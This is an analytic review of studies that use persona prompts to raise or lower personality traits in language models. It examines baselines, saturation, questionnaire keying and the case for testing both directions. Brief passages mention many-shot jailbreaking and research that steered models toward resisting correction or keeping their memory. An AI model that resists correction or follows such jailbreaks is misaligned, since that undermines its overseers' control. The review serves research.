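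P² did better than the naive prompt on this comparison for every trait, although the headline scores often don't show it. When conscientiousness was the requested trait, P² scored 4.92, slightly below the naive prompt (4.96) and the word search (5.00), so a table of requested traits alone would have ranked it last. But a P² portrait of an open person left conscientiousness at 3.50, whereas the naive prompt for openness raised it to 4.79. The longer P² description gave the model a more distinct character.

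The separation was weaker in Alpaca, a much smaller model. With P², it scored 3.96 on conscientiousness when the prompt asked for conscientiousness and 4.50 when it asked for agreeableness. It scored slightly higher on extraversion when the prompt asked for neuroticism (4.33) than when it asked for extraversion (4.25). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to smaller models being less able to keep the traits separate.

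Rewording a prompt could also change a score by more than 0.8 points, even when the requested trait and direction stayed the same. When GPT-4 paraphrased the P² prompts, the five new versions produced openness scores between 3.67 and 4.25, all below the original 4.54. For neuroticism, all five scored above the original 3.75, and one reached 4.50.

### What a low-trait condition would add

A persona prompt can have a general effect, which would occur with any persona, and a specific effect, which depends on the trait. Let *B* be the baseline, *g* the general shift, *h* the specific effect of a prompt for the high end and *l* the specific effect of a prompt for the low end. Then:

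high score = *B* + *g* + *h*

low score = *B* + *g* − *l*

A study that reports only positive induction has only the first equation, which contains two unknowns. Adding a low-trait condition gives a second equation but also a third unknown, so the experimenter still needs an estimate of *g*. A trait-free baseline such as "you are a person" gives the best estimate, and the average under prompts for other traits gives a rough one.

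For conscientiousness under the naive prompt, *B* is 3.83 and the average under other prompts is 4.83, so the general shift *g* is about 1.00 and the specific effect *h* is about 0.13. The small *h* does not mean that the model ignored the word "conscientious", because the general shift left only 0.17 points before the top of the scale, and no positive prompt could have added more than that. A low-trait prompt could have lowered the score by up to 3.83 points.

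The experimenter could also tell the model that it is careless and disorganised. If the score falls to 1.5, the model responds to descriptions of conscientiousness, and *h* is small because the score had little room to rise before reaching the top of the scale. If the score stays at 4.5, almost any persona makes the model claim to be conscientious, and the rise to 4.96 was mostly a side effect of giving it a persona. A table that reports only positive induction would be the same in both cases.

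The general shift can also distort comparisons between positive and negative prompts. If the careless persona scored 3.0, the positive prompt would raise the score 1.13 above the baseline and the negative prompt would lower it by 0.83, so the positive prompt would look stronger. Measured from 4.83, the score after the general shift alone, the specific effects would be 0.13 and 1.83. The general shift would account for most of the positive prompt's rise and offset part of the negative prompt's effect.

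*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* compared dialogues in which the prompt specified a trait with dialogues in which it did not. Naming a trait generally raised its score, most clearly for openness and neuroticism and less so for conscientiousness and agreeableness. The smaller increases could mean that prompts control those two traits poorly, or that the model already scored high on both and had little room to rise. Prompts for carelessness and unkindness would help to decide between these explanations, because high scores would still have room to fall.

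*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) compared a new prompting method with P² and the word search, and all the methods did relatively badly on neuroticism. The paper suggests that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. This is plausible, but prompting only for high traits tests it weakly, because neuroticism is the only trait that is unwelcome when high. If training makes models resist unwelcome traits, prompts for low agreeableness and low conscientiousness should also do badly. If those prompts succeed, the difficulty has more to do with neuroticism itself.

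### The essay test

Jiang and colleagues did test both directions once, using short essays. They gave GPT-3.5 five scenarios, one for each trait, which Kwantes and colleagues had used in 2016 to assess personality from people's writing. For extraversion, the model had to say what it would do while waiting for a late friend at a party full of strangers. For conscientiousness, it had to say what it would do if it were working alone in an office and noticed a strange smell and a haze in the corridor.

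For each trait, raters saw an essay from a model with a high-trait persona, one from a model with a low-trait persona, and a neutral one. They judged whether each persona's essay showed more or less of the trait than the neutral essay. Fifty people rated the P² essays, and another fifty rated the word-search essays. The table shows how often they chose the intended direction, where guessing would give 50%.

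| Trait | P², high | P², low | Word search, high | Word search, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 77% | 90% | 63% | 53% |
| Conscientiousness | 73% | 45% | 70% | 42% |
| Extraversion | 90% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Agreeableness | 88% | 84% | 92% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 74% | 58% | 70% |
| Average | 79% | 77% | 73% | 63% |

On average, raters recognised low-trait personas from P² about as often as high-trait ones. With the word search, they recognised low-trait personas 10 percentage points less often than high-trait ones. If this difference between the methods is real, whether negative induction works as well as positive induction depends partly on how the experimenter builds the prompt. For openness, the low persona was easier to recognise with P², while the high one was easier with the word search.

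Without conscientiousness, the P² averages are 81% for high personas and 85% for low ones, which turns the small advantage of positive prompts into a small advantage of negative prompts. The low-conscientiousness essay in the appendix helps explain the raters' verdict on that trait. Its narrator is frightened and confused but still acts conscientiously, looking for the source of the vapour, calling the maintenance team or the fire department, warning colleagues and leaving the building.

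Each rater answered ten questions, one per trait and direction, so each percentage in the table apparently rests on a single essay. Fifty raters are enough to show reliably how people judge that essay, but not how another essay from the same prompt would turn out. In an example in the main text, also from a low-conscientiousness persona, the narrator would be "tempted to just ignore the situation and carry on with my work". That sentence is not in the appendix essay, so the model wrote more than one version, and raters might have judged the other one quite differently.

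With about 50 judgements per essay, the standard error of one percentage is about 7 points, so 45% is compatible with guessing. (The number of judgements must have varied, because exactly 50 can only give even percentages.) The 2-point gap between the P² averages is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points. The 10-point gap for the word search is about two and a half standard errors, so differences among raters probably do not explain it. But five pairs of essays could easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to the direction of the prompt.

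The raters also judged only the direction of a difference, not its size, so an essay slightly less agreeable than the neutral one counted as much as a cruel one. The low-agreeableness essay in the appendix begins with a narrator who feels "angry and betrayed" because a housemate painted the narrator's room without asking, but it ends with a plan to discuss the matter "in a respectful and non-confrontational manner". Most raters would notice the reduced agreeableness, but the persona is far from the bottom of the scale. High and low personas could therefore have equal success rates even if the sizes of the changes were very different.

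No one rated the essays for changes in untargeted traits either. The low-extraversion narrator feels "anxious and uncomfortable", and the low-openness narrator is anxious about leaving familiar surroundings, so both may also have become more neurotic. The questionnaire could have measured changes in every trait, but the study gives no questionnaire scores for the low personas.

### An extension to sixteen traits

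In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) applied P² to the 16 Personality Factors (16PF), psychologist Raymond Cattell's model, which divides personality more finely than the Big Five. Its traits include warmth, dutifulness, distrust and introversion. The researchers had a language model write a portrait of someone high in each trait, then gave the portraits and a 163-item questionnaire to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in the earlier study, they used P² only to request more of a trait.

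The score for the requested trait fell below its baseline for 11 of the 16 traits with Claude, 10 with Gemini and 3 with GPT-4o. When the prompt described Claude as warm, for example, its warmth score dropped from 4.90 to 2.30. Chittem and colleagues concluded that methods designed for five broad traits do not work as well for a set of narrower traits.

High baselines explain part of this. Without a persona, all three models scored above 4.5 for warmth, emotional stability and complexity. Claude's warmth could rise by only 0.10 points but fall by 3.90, so almost any disturbance would show up as a drop. But the limited room to rise does not explain a drop as large as 2.60 points.

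Another possible explanation is how the items are keyed. The 163 items make up the 16 scales in IPIP's *A Comparison Between the Scales in Cattell's 16 Personality Factor Questionnaire (16PF)*, which gives the number of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in each scale. Under the IPIP scoring rules, an answer of "Very Inaccurate" scores 1 on a forward-keyed item and 5 on a reverse-keyed item. A model that gave this answer to every item would therefore score (7 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 10 = 2.2 on a scale with three reverse-keyed items out of ten. The table compares such scores with Claude's, which are its baseline scores plus the changes that Chittem and colleagues report.

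| Reverse-keyed items | Traits | Score if every answer is "Very Inaccurate" | Claude's scores with P², in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | warmth, imagination, anxiety, introversion, emotionality | 2.2 | 2.3, 2.3, 2.2, 2.6, 2.3 |
| 4 of 10 | assertiveness, gregariousness, sensitivity, distrust | 2.6 | 2.7, 2.7, 2.3, 2.6 |
| 5 of 13 | intellect | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 of 10 | emotional stability, dutifulness, friendliness, reserve, complexity, orderliness | 3.0 | 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 3.0 |

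For 13 of the 16 traits, Claude's score is within 0.1 of the score for answering "Very Inaccurate" to every item. After a successful induction, a score should not depend on how many of the scale's items are reverse-keyed. The scales with unequal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are the informative ones, because giving the same answer to every item on a balanced scale always scores 3.0.

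Most likely, nearly all of Claude's recorded answers were "Very Inaccurate", whichever trait the prompt described. Claude may have rejected every statement about itself, or the software may have recorded "Very Inaccurate" whenever it could not interpret an answer. The published scores fit both explanations. A general keying mistake is less likely, because GPT-4o scored exactly 5.00 on five requested traits, including warmth and introversion. Those scores required it to agree with the forward-keyed items and disagree with the reverse-keyed ones.

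Claude's 11 drops are therefore poor evidence that positive prompts backfire or that P² fails on finer traits. Gemini's scores fit the same pattern for only three traits, so its drops need another explanation. Gemini averaged 2.96 across the 16 requested traits, close to what random answers would give, but individual scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.6. GPT-4o's scores fell on three traits (intellect, sensitivity and complexity), each by 0.8 points or less, and rose on the other 13.

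A low-trait condition would probably have exposed the problem with Claude. If a portrait of a cold person had also produced a warmth score of about 2.3, the researchers would have known that the portrait was not determining the answers. The off-target scores could also have revealed the problem, but for P² Chittem and colleagues report only the change in the requested trait, even though they asked all 163 questions under every prompt. They also report the variance of the item scores only at baseline, where Claude's was 0.30 on the warmth scale. A model that marks every item "Very Inaccurate" has a variance of 3.4 on that scale.

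### Levels instead of directions

Chittem and colleagues then tested their own method, Specific Attribute Control (SAC), which sets a trait to a level from 1 to 5. They report results for levels 1, 3 and 5. In all three models, scores generally fell below the baseline at level 1, stayed near it at level 3 and rose above it at level 5. They thus tested both directions, and they present the regular results as a clear improvement on P².

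The SAC and P² results can't be compared directly because they come from different questions and therefore have different baselines. In SAC, the models answered questions such as "How often do you cheer people up?" on a scale from 1 to 5, while in P² they rated statements. Claude's baseline for warmth was 3.20 on the SAC questions, compared with 4.90 on the P² statements, and its baseline for distrust was 3.80, compared with 1.50. A prompt for more warmth could therefore raise the SAC score by up to 1.80 points but the P² score by only 0.10.

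The SAC prompt also gives the desired level as a number, tells the model to operate at that level and then asks for an answer between 1 and 5, so a model can comply by repeating the number. This may have happened at the low end. The adjectives for level 1 warmth, "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", describe a person with some warmth. A model that followed only the adjectives would have little reason to give the lowest possible answers, so the number may account for much of the fall in scores.

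SAC did examine off-target shifts. When warmth rose, reserve and distrust fell, and when dutifulness rose, so did orderliness. Chittem and colleagues interpret such patterns as evidence that models have learned the structure of human personality. But their prompt told the models that changing one trait might affect others and asked them to answer with that change in mind, so the models could have worked out a plausible relationship between the traits from the instructions. This objection applies less to the off-target shifts in the MPI experiments, because those prompts did not mention effects on other traits.

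### Is one direction ever enough?

Testing only positive induction can be enough for a proof of concept. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether prompts could induce a personality in a language model, and a large rise in the requested trait is a reasonable first answer. A developer who wants a more conscientious assistant may also care little whether the same method can produce a careless one. Each extra condition also costs money and takes time.

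Cost does not explain this gap, though. Jiang and colleagues already had a method for producing low-trait prompts and used it in the essay test, which required paid raters. Giving the five low-trait personas the questionnaire would have taken only 600 more answers per method. Their example of a useful application also involves a low trait, since they say that people favour chatbots that are extraverted and not neurotic. In the positive tables, the P² prompt for extraversion lowered neuroticism to 1.58, so a developer might get a calm chatbot without asking for one, but would not know whether asking directly works better.

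Reporting only one direction is harder to justify when a study claims to control personality in general, because control implies that the user can choose a setting and get it without unintended changes elsewhere. Rajput and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that count success one trait at a time. If a method gets the high or low setting right for 80% of individual traits, and errors on different traits are independent, it will get all five right only 33% of the time. Guessing would get one trait right 50% of the time and all five about 3% of the time.

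A complete report should start with matched prompts for both ends of each trait, printed in full, with the trait level each prompt is meant to produce. To draw conclusions about negation, researchers also need prompts such as "you are not extraverted", because antonyms cannot replace them. Handa, Wu and colleagues, in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, took a step in this direction by building a dataset with equal numbers of high-trait and low-trait responses. They used it to compare prompting with further training and with direct changes to a model's internal activity, and measured differences within each run.

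The report also needs two baselines, one without a persona and one with a persona that has no particular traits. It should give the score of every trait under every prompt, including the traits the prompt did not mention. High and low results should appear separately, because a single figure for the difference hides which prompt changed the score. With each average, the report should give the spread of the item scores, the averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the number of refusals or unreadable answers. With that information, a reader could have diagnosed Claude's scores without reconstructing them from the keying.

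A study needs more than one wording per condition. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments were limited by using a single style of system prompt, and they call for designs that test each of several prompts on several models. Essay tests likewise need several essays per condition, because adding raters cannot make up for having only one text.

None of this requires a large experiment. Five traits, two directions and three wordings make 30 conditions, or 32 with the two baselines. With the 120-item MPI, that is 3,840 answers per model. Negation prompts in three wordings for each trait would add 1,800. The total of 5,640 is about half the 11,520 answers that Chittem and colleagues collected from each model to test SAC.

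## Which way do models move further when prompted in both directions?

Language models moved further when persona prompts pushed them away from a trait than towards it, according to *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024). Much of the difference comes from where the models stood on each trait before prompting. The study tested six small open models on 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and other attitudes. The models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, two of IBM's Granite models and two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. The researchers worked at IBM and published the study in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

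### Statements as prompts

The prompts came from a dataset that Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. For each of 133 dimensions, it has 500 statements that fit the trait and 500 that fit its opposite, with a preference model's rating of how certain each label is. Seventy dimensions had at least 300 confidently labelled statements in each direction, and Miehling and colleagues kept 32 of them to save computing time. They set aside 100 statements per direction for prompts and used the other 200 for questions, so no statement appeared in both.

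The system prompt began "You abide by the following principles" and then listed *k* statements drawn at random from one end of the dimension. The user prompt gave a new statement and asked whether the model would say it, yes or no. For example, a system prompt for conscientiousness might contain "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", and the question might be about taking "a haphazard approach to tasks". The questions used statements from both ends to offset any general preference for "yes".

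All the negative prompts in this benchmark are statements from the opposite pole of a trait. For agreeableness, they include "I am cold and aloof" and "I'm adversarial and antagonistic". The benchmark has no negation prompts, such as "you are not agreeable". On some dimensions, the opposite pole is closer to indifference than to hostility. One negative statement for strong aesthetic preferences is "Aesthetic appearance does not matter so much", and a model would have to change much less to match it than to match "I'm adversarial and antagonistic".

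The researchers recorded whichever answer the model gave a higher probability, "yes" or "no". A prompt that raises the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51% therefore changes the answer, while one that raises it from 51% to 99% does not. The model's score on a dimension, from 0 to 1, is the estimated share of its answers that fit the positive end. Statements with more certain labels get more weight.

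### The steerability index

The steerability index starts with the distance from the baseline to the extreme that the prompt asks for. It subtracts the distance that remains after prompting, then divides the result by the distance between the two extremes. For a positive prompt with *k* statements:

γ⁺ = [*W*(*p*, *p*⁺) − *W*(*p*ₖ, *p*⁺)] / *W*(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)

Here *p* is the baseline, *p*ₖ is the result after prompting, and *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are what the results would be if every answer fitted the positive or negative end. The negative index, γ⁻, measures distances to *p*⁻ instead of *p*⁺. Each *p* is a probability distribution rather than a single number, because a limited set of questions leaves some uncertainty about the true score. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

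On a scale from 0 to 1, these distances are close to the differences between average scores. Llama-3-8B had a baseline of 0.709 for extraversion. If a positive prompt raised the score to 0.90, γ⁺ would be about 0.19, and if a negative prompt lowered it to 0.20, γ⁻ would be about 0.51. An index below zero means that the score moved in the opposite direction to the one prompted.

Miehling and colleagues designed the index to allow fair comparisons between models with different baselines. They describe it as measuring how far a prompt moves a model relative to its "steering capacity", the distance from the baseline to the extreme. But the formula divides by the whole scale, so the index can't exceed the fraction of the scale between the baseline and the extreme. Llama-3-8B's baseline for agreeableness was 0.978, so its highest possible index was about 0.02 for a positive prompt and 0.98 for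 a negative one.

### The effect of one statement

With a single statement in the prompt, the models moved further in the negative direction. Llama-3-8B's average indices were 0.22 for positive prompts and 0.56 for negative ones, or 0.20 and 0.66 on the personality dimensions. Miehling and colleagues conclude that skewed baselines and an asymmetry in how the models respond limit how well prompts can steer current models.

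The averages alone do not establish the second point. If every dimension is approximated as a scale from 0 to 1, an average rise of 0.22 requires an average baseline of at most 0.78, and an average fall of 0.56 requires one of at least 0.56. With a baseline of 0.56, positive prompts moved scores 50% of the way to 1, and negative prompts moved them all the way to 0. With a baseline of 0.78, positive prompts moved scores all the way to 1, and negative prompts moved them 72% of the way to 0. The same two averages therefore fit a model that responds less than fully to positive prompts, to negative prompts, or, by a smaller margin, to both.

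The appendix lists every model's baseline on every dimension. Llama-3-8B's average is 0.75, and 25 of its 32 baselines are above 0.5. A model that started at 0.75 and followed every prompt perfectly would have a positive index of 0.25 and a negative index of 0.75, three times as large. Llama-3-8B's actual negative index was only about two and a half times its positive one. The other five models had average baselines between 0.68 and 0.75, so they would all look much easier to push down than up if they followed every prompt perfectly.

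Random answering could also account for part of the negative movement. If an odd prompt made a model answer at random, its scores would move towards 0.5, which counts as a large fall wherever the baseline is high. This cannot explain most of Llama-3-8B's result, because its average score fell to about 0.19 under negative prompts, well below 0.5. Random answers would also have produced a negative index of about 0.25 and a positive index below zero.

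Measuring changes in log odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, also allows for the baseline. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses this measure to compare opposite influences on moral choices. In its worked example, one prompt raises the share of choices that favour the young from 60% to 80%, a change of 0.98 in log odds, while the opposite prompt raises the share that favour the old from 40% to 45%, a change of 0.20. Log odds have no upper limit, and a given change in percentage points produces a larger change in log odds near 0% or 100%.

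The table shows three measures applied to Llama-3-8B's averages. The figures for room and log odds are approximate because they combine the published indices with average baselines, on the assumption that each dimension has equal weight.

| Measure | All dimensions, positive | All dimensions, negative | Personality, positive | Personality, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole scale (steerability index) | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
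| Share of the room to move | 88% | 75% | 65% | 95% |
| Change in log odds | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

On average across all dimensions, negative prompts had much more effect by the first measure, slightly less by the second and about the same by the third. The positive prompts' small lead on the second measure would disappear if the average baseline were 0.72 instead of 0.75. The overall averages are therefore weak evidence of resistance in either direction.

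### Personality dimensions

For personality, however, negative prompts have the larger effect on all three measures. The personality columns are based on the assumption that the category consists of the six dimensions below, which cover four of the Big Five and two "dark" traits. The published indices are only consistent with an average baseline between 0.66 and 0.80. The six dimensions average 0.69, which is within that range, while the four Big Five traits alone would average 0.90.

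| Dimension | Llama-3-8B's baseline (room to fall) | Room to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.978 | 0.022 |
| Openness | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Extraversion | 0.709 | 0.291 |
| Narcissism | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| Psychopathy | 0.270 | 0.730 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Narcissism and psychopathy account for nearly four fifths of the room for personality scores to rise. The positive average for personality therefore depends mainly on how far one statement can make the model sound narcissistic or psychopathic, and only slightly on whether a prompt can make it kinder or more organised.

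The averages also limit the possible results for individual traits. For the negative index to reach 0.66, the prompts must have produced at least 90% of the possible decrease in agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion taken together. The positive prompts for narcissism and psychopathy can have produced only about 50 to 85% of the possible increase. Both sets of prompts ask for conduct that developers generally discourage, so on these six dimensions, lowering a trait seems to have been an easier way to produce an unwelcome change than raising one. But asking a model to be psychopathic is much more extreme than asking it to be untidy, and two dark traits are a small sample.

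The strength of the statements may also matter. Almost anyone would accept "It is important to be kind", while few people would call themselves "adversarial and antagonistic". The dataset's confidence ratings measure how clearly a statement belongs to one end of a dimension, not how strong it is.

### What counts as positive

In this benchmark, "positive" means only that the name of the dimension applies. Risk-seeking and risk-aversion, for example, are separate dimensions, so "I prefer to avoid risks as much as possible" is a negative statement for risk-seeking but would be a positive one for risk-aversion. An average over both dimensions therefore mixes requests for caution with requests for daring in both the positive and the negative direction.

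Risk-seeking and risk-aversion are not exact opposites in the baselines. If they were, each model's scores on the two would add up to 1, but the total was above 1 for all six models. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 0.477 for risk-seeking and 0.898 for risk-aversion, a total of 1.375. Its total was higher in politics, at 1.574, with 0.990 for liberal and 0.584 for conservative views. Baselines therefore depend on both the model's default character and the statements the dataset contains for each dimension.

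Some dimensions concern risks from AI itself, and on these a higher score is often more worrying. Llama-3-8B scored 0.957 for not wanting its memory erased, so a positive prompt could barely raise the score. It scored 0.302 for willingness to use physical force for good ends, which a positive prompt could raise much further. A model can therefore have more room to move either toward an unsafe trait or away from it, so an average across these dimensions does not show whether safe or unsafe behaviour is easier to induce.

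### Longer prompts

Miehling and colleagues also increased the number of statements, *k*, and plotted each index against it. These steerability curves show whether more prompting produces more change. A curve can be flat because the model responds little to the prompt or because it has already reached the end of the scale. After one statement, Llama-3-8B's average score was within about 0.03 of the top under positive prompts, but still about 0.19 from the bottom under negative ones. Extra statements could therefore add more to the negative index than to the positive one, widening the apparent asymmetry even if the model responded equally well to both kinds of prompt.

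Adding statements sometimes weakens the effect, so some of the curves are not monotonic. The researchers give Phi-3-medium as an example and suggest a link with many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour until the model imitates them. Defences against this attack might also make a model resist a long list of principles.

Distraction is another possible cause. When the researchers asked for answers in a fixed format, many models followed it much less reliably once the system prompt contained persona statements. A long list of statements might similarly distract a model from the yes-or-no question. Distraction should make the curves fall even when the statements are harmless, such as ones about kindness or tidiness, whereas defences against jailbreaking should make them fall mainly when the statements describe harmful conduct.

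The benchmark cannot detect shifts on dimensions other than the prompted one, because each statement is labeled for only one dimension. It also has no second baseline with principles that don't describe a trait.

### Unusual combinations of traits

A prompt can also fail because one part of a persona conflicts with another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) studied "incongruous" personas, which combine a demographic group with an opinion that is less common in that group. One example is a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They based the combinations on American survey data and asked seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to write statements as each persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its judgements agreed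 closely with human raters'.

The table shows the average percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

| Topic | Opinion only | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Adding a group that usually holds the opinion made almost no difference, but adding one that usually rejects it lowered the success rate by 5 to 16 percentage points. The average gap between typical and unusual combinations of group and opinion was 9.7 points. When models failed, they sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical opinion instead of the opposite one the prompt had asked for. On gender, however, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both kinds of persona (98.0% and 98.6%).

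A prompt that sets a trait low could therefore fail because of the rest of the persona. "Cold and aloof" may work well by itself but less well in a persona that is also a devoted nurse. Miehling and colleagues changed one dimension at a time, so their results probably overstate how easily a negative prompt would work within a detailed persona.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether a model's own survey answers predicted which opinions it could express. Models were more successful with the opinion they had chosen in the survey only 51.5% of the time, and survey answers explained less than 2% of the variation in success. Baselines can still matter in the IBM benchmark, because its steerability index measures how far a model moves, while Liu and colleagues count how often it reaches the requested opinion, which can be 100% wherever the model starts. Judged by its final position, Llama-3-8B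 did better with positive prompts across the 32 dimensions. It ended about 97% of the way from the negative end of the scale to the positive end, compared with 81% of the way in the other direction with negative prompts.

Somewhat newer models also do poorly with unusual personas. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models the backstories of survey respondents, whose views often didn't match the stereotypes of their groups. With only a prompt, the models predicted the respondents' answers correctly 27 to 29% of the time. All three scored 13.8% on politics and 24.5% on journalism, which suggests they gave the same default answers whatever the persona. Training additional components raised overall accuracy to between 38 and 41%.

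*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that HER-32B, one of the models it tested, sometimes refused to write an introduction for a persona it treated as contradictory.

### Newer models

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, 2026) describes IBM's later toolkit for comparing steering methods, which could make it easier to repeat the persona benchmark on current models. The more recent studies below cover fewer dimensions or use other methods rather than repeating the benchmark, but several also find that models move further in one direction than the other.

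*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas and placed their answers on two axes, one economic and one running from libertarian to authoritarian. Larger models were easier to steer, most clearly in Google's Gemma family. Longer persona descriptions helped larger models reach the economic extremes, but not models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Size alone did not remove the imbalance between directions, and both model families in the study still moved more easily in some directions than in others. With an authoritarian left-wing persona, for example, models gave libertarian answers to some social questions. The models almost always answered, so refusals do not explain the imbalance. The IBM benchmark used only small models, so its averages may understate how far a larger model would move.

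*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) prompted GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B for high and low levels of six traits. The prompt for high conscientiousness moved Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 0.008 standard deviations, too little to analyse its effect on other traits. All six low-trait prompts moved the same model enough for this analysis. In the IBM benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's baseline conscientiousness score was 0.814, near the top of that scale too.

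The same pattern appears when researchers change a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found a strong effect when pushing models to resist correction and a smaller one when pushing them to accept it. The paper attributes the difference to the models already accepting correction most of the time. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tried to strengthen many traits in two models. In one model, the impoliteness score rose by 40.8 points, while the respectfulness score fell by 1.6. A high baseline could explain why respectfulness did not rise, but it would not explain the fall.

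Comparing the high and low versions of a prompt directly avoids the need for a baseline. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, and measured the difference in log odds between the answers. This shows how far apart the two prompts leave a model, but not which of them moved it. In all six models tested for this, effects measured with one wording predicted the effects of a new wording less well than estimates fitted to the new wording did, so a single prompt format is a weak basis for general claims. The IBM figures all come from statements listed as principles, and the balance between positive and negative prompts could change if the same traits appeared in a description of a person.

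## Does the difference follow the prompt's direction or the model's default character?

Negative prompts may move models further because lowering a trait is easier than raising one, or because most of the negative prompts in these studies oppose the default character that training has given the model. Under the second explanation, a prompt for less kindness has a larger effect than a prompt for more kindness because assistants are already kind.

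Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by testing traits for which a low score is desirable, but not by testing agreeableness alone. Such traits include neuroticism and the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy).

However, training can limit a prompt's effect in either direction. It may leave a model so close to the desirable end of a trait that it has little room to move further (saturation). It may also make the model harder to move towards the undesirable end, even though it has plenty of room (resistance).

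| The prompt asks for | If lowering is easier as such | If saturation dominates | If resistance dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less agreeableness | Large shift | Large shift | Small shift |
| More agreeableness | Small shift | Small shift | Large shift, if there is room |
| Less neuroticism or manipulation | Large shift | Small shift | Large shift, if there is room |
| More neuroticism or manipulation | Small shift | Large shift | Small shift |

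The large specific effect of Jiang and colleagues' neuroticism prompts fits saturation, but they gave questionnaire scores for only one direction.

### Clinical scales

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested both directions on traits that are mostly undesirable at high levels. It adapted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements, and scored 15 of its scales, including anxiety, depression, anger and cynicism.

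Each prompt started with an ordinary persona, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising. The researchers then added a description that pushed one scale down, slightly up or strongly up. For depression, the negative description began "I am always in a good mood and laugh a lot", while the strong one described severe depression with persistent guilt and apathy. They combined each of the 45 descriptions with 100 personas and compared the scores with those of the same personas without a description, to remove the general effect of having a persona.

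In large instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2 and Llama 3, the strong descriptions raised the score in 98 to 100% of cases, and the negative ones lowered it in 95 to 97%. The negative descriptions should have done better if lowering a trait were inherently easier. Their slightly lower success rate fits saturation, especially as the scoring rule counted a tie as a failure. A persona that already rejected every depressed statement could not score any lower, so even a perfectly effective negative description would have been counted as a failure.

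These percentages show only how often scores moved in the right direction. The study averages its effect sizes across the three kinds of description, so they don't show whether the strong descriptions moved scores further than the negative ones.

The baselines support the idea that training moves models towards the welcome end of a trait. Vasiliuk and colleagues standardised the scores so that 50 is the average across models and 10 points are one standard deviation. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had no training as an assistant, scored 51 for depression and 52 for anger. The instruction-tuned version scored 42 and 40. Gemma-2-9B fell from 63 to 45 for depression and from 60 to 42 for anger. Falcon-7B moved the other way, but its instruction-tuned version answered "true" to 96% of the statements, so its scores are weak evidence about its character.

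Not every negative description fully matched the model's default character. The one for anxiety fits the model's low default anxiety but conflicts with its default politeness, because it also describes someone careless, self-centred, rude and cynical. A model that didn't adopt the rudeness might also have failed to adopt the fearlessness, which would lower the success rate of negative prompts for reasons unrelated to saturation.

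### Six traits, high and low

*The Illusion of Debiasing* used the HEXACO model of personality, which resembles the Big Five but adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility. The prompts began "Act as someone with the following characteristics" and listed four features of a person high or low in one trait. Each model completed a 100-item questionnaire 15 times per condition, and the researchers compared its answers with those it gave without a persona.

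According to the paper, high prompts raised and low prompts lowered every trait in all three models. That includes a near-zero rise in conscientiousness for Llama-3.1-8B. The 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from −0.264 to 0.291 standard deviations, so the true shift could have been in either direction. Prompts can therefore move every trait in the intended direction and still have very unequal effects.

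The analysis of off-target shifts gives some indirect evidence about size. For each prompt, the researchers divided the change in the other traits by the change in the requested trait, then measured how far the results were from the corresponding relationships in people. When the requested trait barely moves, the division makes this error large and very uncertain, with a long upper tail. Three of Llama's results look like this:

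- High extraversion: 1.63, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.07
- High openness: 1.69, from 1.05 to 4.49
- Low agreeableness: 1.29, from 0.87 to 2.34

Most of Llama's other intervals are much narrower. The first two results, like the one for conscientiousness, are consistent with saturation. The third may be a case of resistance, since an agreeable model should have had plenty of room to score lower. But the low-agreeableness prompt was also mild. It described someone who holds grudges, is "rather critical" of others and stubbornly defends their views, which is much less extreme than "unkind" or "cruel".

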